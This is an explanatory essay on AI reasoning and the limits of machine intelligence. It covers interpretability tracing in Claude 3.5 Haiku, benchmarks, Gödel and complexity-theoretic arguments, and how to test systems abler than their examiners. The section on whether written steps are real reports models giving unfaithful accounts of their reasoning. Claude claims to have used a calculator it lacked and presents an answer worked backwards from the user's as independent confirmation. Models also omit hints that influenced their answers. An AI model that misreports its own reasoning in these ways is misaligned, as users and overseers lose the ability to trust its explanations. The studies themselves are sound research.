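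The models in this dispute are now several generations old. The long software tasks that AI systems often completed by late 2026 require far more than 40 correct steps in a row, so the models' collapse on Apple's test in 2025 was a poor guide to how much work models would soon be able to do. This does not prove that the newer systems would pass that test. A programmer can run the code, see an error and fix it, whereas the models Apple tested had to get the whole list of moves right without a board to look at.

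### Tracing a calculation inside a model

Puzzle scores don't show how a model reached its answers, so some researchers have tried to observe the process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. A single artificial neuron is hard to interpret because it is usually involved in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often match a recognisable idea, such as Texas. They could then trace how features affected one another and test their findings by changing features in the original model.

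The simplest example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". This answer could come from a learned association between Dallas and Austin, or from two steps that first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital. Tracing the model's internal activity suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

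To check this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, without changing the sentence. Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, so the Texas step had helped determine the original answer. This is close to responding to a reason, since changing the intermediate fact led Claude to the right conclusion for the new fact. The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the shortcut and the two-step route were working at the same time.

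Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 looks less human. One path in the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits and works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The answer is 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. People also memorise that 6 plus 9 is 15, but at school they learn to write down the 5 and carry the 1.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that it had done this. They think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately.

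The unusual method carried over to new settings. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, where it helped predict when an observation would end, and in references to a journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 should date from 1995 (36 + 1959 = 1995). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude's predicted year changed to 1998. A method can therefore be quite unlike the one people learn at school and still be general enough to use in tasks that don't explicitly ask for addition.

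A medical example bears on the argument by Floridi and colleagues that language models only appear to infer the best explanation. Claude read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The text never named the condition, but features for it were active inside the model, along with weaker ones for gallbladder disease. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude instead suggested loss of appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. It had represented two possible explanations, and the stronger one determined which symptom it suggested. Claude was choosing what to check next, but it did not check the diagnosis against the world, which Floridi and colleagues require. This was also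 a textbook case, and real diagnosis is much less clear-cut.

These examples show that such processes exist in at least one model, but not how common they are. The tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they published some of the successes. Even in those cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The switch from Austin to Sacramento is evidence against the claim that language models never do more than match surface patterns, but it is compatible with the claim that they mostly do so.

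### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Reasoning models write out their steps, but Lindsey and colleagues found that these steps only sometimes match how the model reached its answer. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude used the square root of 64, as it wrote. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have. In a third case, the user needed five times that cosine and mentioned having got 4. Claude worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as a cosine it had calculated independently and said the result confirmed the user's answer.

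Researchers plant hints in questions to measure how often a model's chain of thought leaves out what influenced its answer. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If it switches to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. A 2025 Anthropic study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

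Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. A model's training method predicted this share better than the model's size did.

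These percentages are rough, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, according to Young. A keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the private chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers written for the user. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Some of the gap may instead arise because a model can mention a hint in its chain of thought without saying that it relied on it.

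"Reasoning Theater", a 2026 study described in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), used probes, which are simple programs that try to read a model's answer from its internal activity. It found that models sometimes settled on an answer early but went on producing what looked like reasoning. On hard problems, the written steps can't all come after the decision, because a model may need the result of one line to work out the next. An older experiment by Lanham and colleagues, which Young also describes, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that how much the answers changed depended on the task.

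People also often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes one of their experiments, in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by citing a plausible cause rather than by observing the real one.

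Claude's account of carrying the 1 looks like the same kind of mistake. The shoppers' false explanations for choosing their stockings do not show that they cannot reason, and neither does a false explanation from a model. Because a convincing explanation does not show that a model can reason, any argument for machine reasoning is weaker if it relies on how sensible a chain of thought looks. Experiments such as the Texas swap are therefore more valuable, since they do not depend on what the model writes about itself.

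### The same ratings by different criteria

An AI system and a person can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared how six language models, experts and ordinary people judged news outlets in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. The expert ratings came from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that assess the press. The models and the ordinary participants followed the same structured procedure so the researchers could compare their criteria as well as their ratings.

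The models often matched the experts' ratings, but their criteria differed from people's. Loru and colleagues suggest the models may rely on associations between words and on general statistical expectations instead of judging the content in context. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when something that sounds plausible takes the place of checking. One of them, Walter Quattrociocchi, later used the study in his reply to Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues.

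A model might, for example, rate a website as unreliable because it has learned that the site's name often appears near the word "conspiracy". Experts might give the site the same rating because they have found invented stories on it. The model's method works well for established outlets, which other people have already written about. It would work much less well for a new site that publishes invented stories in the sober style of a news agency, or for a respected newspaper whose new owner has sacked the fact-checkers.

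Many readers would also be fooled, because they judge a newspaper by its reputation and tone. The study provides evidence that models and people weigh factors differently, which suggests where models might go wrong. Researchers would need ratings of unfamiliar outlets to show that models do go wrong there, and more often than people.

### Easy questions asked several times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test from Google researchers, directly measures failures on tasks that most people find easy. It has 544 questions in 20 categories. In one question, the test-taker sees several mugs of coffee and must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, the task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

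The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and a whole family of questions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score on this measure, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The least reliable model scored 18.6%, although it could get at least one answer right in almost every family.

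Occasional, independent mistakes could explain most of the fall from about 97% to about 86%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97^4, or about 89%, of the time. The five best models also got at least one answer right in every family, so they evidently had the abilities the questions required but sometimes failed to apply them. Someone who had only memorised an answer would instead fail on the variants every time.

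Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in a way that makes models look worse than they would on easy questions in general. At least one of five models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd. People also make careless mistakes, and the exam requires only that a majority of people can do the tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. A model that misreads a picture may still reason correctly from the misreading.

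People would not score 100% for consistency either, at least in surveys. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave the same answer to reworded questions about their values about 85% of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight did so every time. Changing one's mind about a value is not a mistake in the way that miscounting mugs is. Still, if reasoning means giving the same answer whenever the logic is the same, as Højer's measure implies, all nine models did better than people. But repeating an answer is not enough to show reasoning. Scout repeated its own answers about 93% of the time, yet it contradicted itself on opposing statements about personality 21% of the time, more often than people did.

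### Whether the prediction has held up

Critics who expect AI systems that use the wrong process to fail on new problems need to show that the systems' scores drop much more than people's do, and that further training will not close the gap. The mathematics competition comes closest to testing the first claim directly. Between the 2024 and 2025 papers, people's scores rose and the models' scores fell, as the critics predicted for models of that time. The comparison is loose, because the models and the people did not sit the papers under the same conditions.

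The prediction in the second part has failed as a general claim about systems that predict tokens. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on most levels of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, and AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics. Following rules with symbols, which Apple's models did so poorly, is now one category of a test on which the leading models are right at least 96% of the time and fail mainly at pictures. It is still reasonable to make the narrower claim that models are less dependable than their best work suggests and make errors where people do not expect them.

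A critic can reply that developers have only widened the range of familiar problems. If a company trains a model on millions of invented puzzles, the next puzzle will probably resemble one of them, so a high score will not show whether the model has learned to reason or has just seen more puzzles. The studies of Claude models offer evidence for both views. Claude 3.5 Haiku reused the same internal addition step in sums, astronomical tables and journal references, as a general method would. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a different model, went wrong in the 12-disk puzzle at a point it had handled correctly in the 10-disk one.

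The difference may not matter much for most of the work that people might hand over to AI by 2100, because most of that work resembles something done before. It would matter most in situations without precedent. Doctors who see the first patients with a new disease have no earlier cases to copy, and they make many mistakes. To find out whether a machine would make more, researchers would have to give doctors and the machine real or simulated patients with a disease that no textbook describes.

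## Arguments that human-level machine intelligence cannot be built

Some critics argue that machines will never match human intelligence, which would make the claim false for 2100 and any later date. John Searle is not one of them, since he assumed in his Chinese room thought experiment that the room gives perfect answers.

An argument that human-level machine intelligence cannot be built only requires machines to fall short of humans at something, so success on some tasks cannot refute it. But if the argument implies that no machine could do a particular task, a machine doing that task counts against it.

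Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, sorts these arguments by the limit they allege. Human-level language might be uncomputable, so no computer could produce it, however long it ran. It might be computable but take far too long to compute. Or a suitable program might exist, but no machine could learn it from a feasible amount of data.

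### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system consists of axioms (starting assumptions) and mechanical rules for deriving further claims from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a claim and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic, there is some true claim about numbers that the system cannot prove.

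For any such system S, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, now called a "Gödel sentence", that amounts to "S does not prove this sentence". If S proved it, S could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts the sentence, so S would be inconsistent. If S is consistent, then, it does not prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

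1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has fixed starting assumptions and operations, so one could write it down as a formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, the machine can never produce its Gödel sentence.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the axioms does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

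Turing had answered this objection in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has such limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human mind has none. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who outwits one machine has not outwitted all machines at once. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley later illustrated a similar limit in Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can assert without contradiction.

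The weakest step is the third. Gödel's proof shows that *if* S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and S can prove that much itself. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas before the paper came out.

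Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. A truly inconsistent system could prove any statement, whereas people reject many statements as false. But people can take years to notice a mistake. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, published in 1879, contained an error that nobody exposed until 1890. Paul Benacerraf also objected that a formal system matching the mind might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence.

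The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave a new version in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
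4. F′ cannot prove that sentence, yet by supposition F′ can do all the reasoning I have just done.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

David Chalmers thinks the second step is the most vulnerable, and argues that claiming to know one's own soundness itself leads to a contradiction. Penrose answered that only the results mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true have to be sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague. A mathematician in 1885 might well have regarded Kempe's proof as unassailable.

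Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain kind are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, likewise holds that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is not a machine.

Even if the Gödel argument succeeded, it would rule out only an exact match between a mind and a computer. Lucas said his argument did not make the mind "uniformly better" than a machine, only better in one respect. A machine that could never assert its own Gödel sentence might still outperform every human at medicine, business and nearly all of mathematics. It would then meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, though arguably not Good's, which allows no exceptions. Penrose's argument also applies only to ordinary computers. He thinks consciousness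 depends on quantum processes in the brain, and a different kind of device might also use such processes.

The computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 do not count against Lucas's argument, because a proof that passes a checker is a proof within a formal system. Stronger evidence against it would be a program that reproduced all of a mathematician's judgements, including those about which formal systems to trust.

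### The claim that no machine can learn to behave like a person

A more recent argument grants that the mind may be a computation and denies that anyone could build one by machine learning. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies this condition:

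Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- **s** is a situation, described in **n** bits.
- **B** is the set of all possible behaviours, and **B_s** contains those that people might show in situation s.
- **|B_s|/|B|** is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like.
- **ε(n)** is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. It may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast.

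If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. The program only has to do slightly better than that, and Dr Ingenia's method does not have to find such a program every time.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that this task is intractable, meaning that no tractable method exists for it, though a slow one may. A method is tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. With n = 100, a computer doing a billion steps per second finishes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for 2^n steps. Proofs of this kind depend on widely believed but unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, which is roughly the assumption that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check.

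The proof connects AI-by-Learning with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees examples of strings of bits, each with an answer of 0 or 1. It also has a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is the case. A 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara shows that this is intractable. The argument then goes as follows:

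1. Suppose that a tractable method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each answer as a behaviour.
3. Test the programs that M finds on fresh examples.
4. If the best one clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which is impossible, so M does not exist.

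Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks like a human mind without being one. An intractable problem would still be intractable in 2100.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in the second step. M is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof allows its data to come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn from such structured data and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance.

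If AI-by-Learning instead means learning from any such source, the proof works, but it shows only that some patterns that look learnable are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It does not show that human-level intelligence is too hard to learn.

Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would imply that no machine can learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is lighter or darker than medium grey.

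Van Rooij and colleagues say that they made Dr Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. They made it easier in some ways, such as by giving her perfect data, but they also required her method to cope with sources quite unlike human behaviour, which may make her task much harder.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for the assumptions built into a learning method, since the right assumptions can make a hard problem easy. One possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out procedures that are very hard to infer from their results, such as encrypting a message. But people usually do this with pen and paper, and their written steps might reveal the method if the data included them. If the data left out both those steps and a secret key, a failure to predict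 the encrypted message would be weak evidence about human intelligence.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn. His 2026 paper also argues from evolution that if physical processes could not tractably produce creatures with human-level language, the appearance of people on Earth would have been almost impossibly unlikely. This is a reason to doubt the broader conclusion that making a human-level mind is infeasible. It does not refute the claim about Dr Ingenia's task, because evolution did not learn from records of human behaviour.

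Existing systems also fit poorly with the theorem as van Rooij and colleagues apply it, because the bar is so low. Suppose a program behaves like a person half the time in a tenth of situations and guesses at random in the rest. If guessing succeeds 1% of the time, the program scores 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1%, or 5.9%, well above the 1% expected by chance. Writing is part of human behaviour, and language models predict what people write next far better than chance.

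Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that intractability concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so no result at one level of complexity refutes it. They also expect rigorous tests to show that seemingly human-like systems behave differently from people. Zhao and colleagues' statistical model gives this some support, since it could usually tell GPT-5's answers from people's. But a machine can be easy to recognise and still match human behaviour much better than random guessing would. The best evidence against van Rooij and colleagues would be a learning method that kept doing better than chance as situations grew more complex, without needing an unmanageable increase in computation.

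Even a sound proof would concern human-like behaviour rather than human-level performance. Van Rooij and colleagues say their proof covers both, but under their definition a machine gets credit only for what a person might do. A chess program would get no credit for finding a winning move that no human would play, so a machine could fail Dr Ingenia's test because it outperformed people.

### The brain as a complex system

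Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the broadest claim: that AI equal to or better than human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. The first edition of their book came out in 2022, and the second keeps the same core argument, which an abstract on PhilPeople, a website for philosophers, sets out in two premises:

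1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which is a complex dynamic system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that allows it to operate inside a computer.
3. So no computer can equal or exceed human intelligence.

A complex dynamic system, such as the atmosphere, has many parts that keep changing and affecting one another. According to the National Association of Scholars' *Will Machines Rule the World?*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI is a logic system, while human intelligence is a complex system of the kind found throughout living organisms.

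The conclusion also depends on the premise that a machine can match an ability only by running a model of the system that has it. This premise is false for many abilities. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain. Van Rooij and colleagues, who also reject the idea that anyone can build a human-level mind, give the example of sorting a list, which brains, computers or even water pipes can do, using many different procedures. Kempt and Lavie similarly argue that machine speech can be fundamentally different from human speech without being worse.

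A model can also be useful without being exact. To outperform people, a machine only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes than they do. Meteorologists cannot calculate the atmosphere exactly, but their computers predict tomorrow's rain better than a farmer looking at the sky.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess and sorting have fixed rules, whereas conversation and social life do not. Their book has chapters arguing that machines will not master human language or social interaction, and they might say that these abilities require a model of the whole system. But language models learn from text that people have produced, rather than starting from equations for the brain, and so far this has taken them much further in conversation than hand-written rules ever did.

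Unlike the arguments from Gödel's theorem, this one would make the claim about 2100 false if it were correct, because it rules out human-level performance by computers as well as human-like thought. It also makes testable predictions. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Developers train today's language models largely with calculus and the multiplication of large tables of numbers, so the argument would fail if a system built this way mastered language and social interaction.

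The systems of 2026 have made human-level machine intelligence more plausible, but they have not settled whether it can be built. GPT-5 passed the 15-minute Turing test, but social life involves much more than briefly passing for a stranger over text. A mediator in a long dispute between neighbours has to remember old grievances, notice when someone is holding back, and keep the trust of both sides for months. A fair test would give some disputes to a machine and similar ones to experienced mediators, then compare how many of the neighbours in each group were still on speaking terms a year later.

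## Examining a machine abler than its examiners

In most tests, someone who knows the answers checks the work of someone who may not, as when a French teacher marks a French exam. If AI comes to outperform people, nobody will know the answers to the questions that would best show it. Ordinary tests in mathematics and physics already have this problem.

### Why ordinary tests fail near human level

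A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, reached saturation in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds to 98%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位, reports that Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. ARC-AGI-3 is not saturated in the same sense, because Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and came close to 100% only in the other set-up.

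A test often fails to detect even large differences in ability near the top of its scale. Suppose one machine can solve 99% of problems of a certain kind and another 99.9%, so the first fails ten times as often. On a 50-question test, the first gets full marks about 61% of the time (0.99^50) and the second about 95% of the time (0.999^50). More often than not, both get full marks and the test shows no difference.

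Harder questions would separate them again, but someone has to write the questions and know the answers. The questions also have to stay secret, because they can leak into training data, as some of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K probably did.

To avoid leaks, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built *TheoPhysEval* from 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one without AI in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. One problem is to redo a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions for the four-dimensional case. One of the original paper's authors took about a day to adapt the equations and solve them on a computer.

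GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web, for an average of under $3 each. Without the web it solved 46, although many of the problems rely on formulas from the research literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of that literature. They also cannot rule out that the answers leaked, because some of the physicists had used AI tools to work them out.

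Errors in the answer key made Astra seem at first to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the physicists who had set these problems, the physicists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After they corrected the mistakes, Astra's answer was right in every case.

A faulty answer key can put machines in the wrong order. If the key to a 100-question test has six wrong answers, a perfect machine scores 94. A weaker machine that makes the same six mistakes as the examiners, and gets two other questions wrong, scores 98. Errors like these matter little when machines score about 50, but they can decide the ranking when scores are in the nineties. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has started an initiative to audit benchmarks.

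The physicists could settle the disagreements by redoing the calculations, but that will not always be possible. If a machine's answer differs from the key and nobody can follow the machine's working, the examiners cannot tell whether the machine or the key is wrong. Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key also misses any mistake that the machine and the examiners share.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

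Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but they could check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 in a few seconds. The person who checks the answer doesn't need to be as good at arithmetic as the person who found it.

The Jacobian conjecture shows how wide this gap can be. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. Mathematicians had worked on it for decades. Adamczewski and Bloom recount in *FrontierMath Erdős* that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three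 dimensions, which he said he had found using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

Anyone who has taken a university course in calculus can check a counterexample of this kind:

1. Work out the nine derivatives of the map and combine them into the determinant. The variables should all cancel, leaving a non-zero number.
2. Put two different points into the map and confirm that they give the same result. No map can undo that, because it would have to send one point back to two places.

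The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

Most results need a long proof instead, and a mistake in one line can ruin it. A proof checker is a program that goes through a proof line by line. The author, whether a person or a machine, writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has roughly these steps:

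1. By definition, a number is even if it equals 2 × k for some whole number k.
2. Let a = 2 × k and b = 2 × m.
3. Then a + b = 2 × k + 2 × m = 2 × (k + m).
4. Since k + m is a whole number, a + b is even.

A proof checker is a program that uses a fixed list of rules to confirm that each line of a proof follows from the definitions, from earlier lines or from a theorem already in its library. If any line fails, it rejects the proof. The part of the program that applies the rules is small enough for experts to inspect, so they can trust the result without trusting the author or even understanding the proof.

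People know from a computer-checked proof that an AI system has settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September 2026, showing that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

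A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. If someone formalising a conjecture about sums of two primes typed "numbers" instead of "primes", the checker would accept a trivial proof. A person has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which is much less work than checking the proof.

Checking becomes a lot of work when results arrive in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call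 normal at the frontier of mathematics.

Without a proof checker to give an exact score, experts have to read the proofs. First Proof, a challenge that gives AI systems unpublished research problems, relies on mathematicians to mark the answers. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got "six or seven" of ten problems right in the second batch, in June 2026.

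### What a correct proof says about ability

A checked proof shows that the answer is right, but it is weaker evidence of the machine's ability, because judging that also requires knowing how the proof was produced. Adamczewski and Bloom list four complaints Tao made in a 2026 lecture about how AI proofs are announced. Companies announce their successes but not their failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost. Outsiders cannot tell how much mathematicians guided the system. They also often cannot tell how much of the solution was already in the literature.

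The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute of this sort. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI started using the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but it is stronger evidence of the machine's ability if the machine came up with the method itself.

OpenAI did disclose how many problems it tried for its October release. Leech and colleagues report that the company had given the model about 4,000 major open problems, so it claimed results on about 9% of them. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing time on average, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof.

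Adamczewski and Bloom designed a benchmark to answer most of Tao's complaints. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open, based on their interest and difficulty. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without human help and for no more than $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other systems solved none.

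A benchmark of open problems has no answer key that could contain mistakes or be leaked. The 3% score also means something very different from a pupil's 3%, because mathematicians had solved none of the 68 problems. The benchmark doesn't report how many of the problems mathematicians solved over the same period, but that would be easy to add. They will presumably solve some, and one could record how many they solve each year and what their salaries cost.

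The difficulty of an open problem is hard to know in advance, though. It may have stayed open because it is extremely difficult, or because few people have tried it. A machine that solved 20 of the 68 would have done something nobody else had, but the result would not show how far ahead of people it was.

### Work, contests and forecasts judged by results

Most paid work has no proof checker, but a client can often tell whether a job is good without being able to do it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) relies on such judgments. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that professionals have already been paid to complete. The score is the share of projects in which judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

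| AI system | Score | Date of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | November 2026 |

The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). GPT-6 Astra's abilities are uneven. It solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, which very few people could attempt, but matched an ordinary professional on only about a fifth of the freelance jobs.

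The index can show that AI has caught up with professionals, but it is less suited to showing how far AI has gone past them. A machine that is slightly better than the freelancer on every project scores 100%, as does one that is better than every freelancer alive. The index also compares the machine only with the professional who did each job, who may not have been the best available. And judges can only mark down faults they notice, so they may rate an architect's drawings as excellent even if the roof built from them would leak three winters later.

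Contests avoid the need to judge quality at all. People can no longer tell whether a chess program's moves are good, but they can see who won. Chess players have ratings based on their results, and under the standard formula a player who is d points ahead can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw is worth ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. If program A leads the world champion by 400 points and program B leads A by 400 points, B is 800 points above the champion, even if the two never play. The scale therefore still works when nobody alive could win a game. It measures only chess, but the same method would work for negotiation, trading or any other activity in which one side can beat another.

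Forecasts are similar, because examiners can eventually check them against what happened, even if they don't understand how the machine made them. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a machine gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. Its score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16. Someone who says 50% every day scores 0.25.

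Judging a machine by its results can be slow. Examiners who want to know whether it is good at predicting events ten years ahead have to wait ten years, and by then the machine is long out of date. Results are also weak evidence about any single decision, because a chess program can win despite a bad move in the middle of the game, and a good forecaster can be unlucky.

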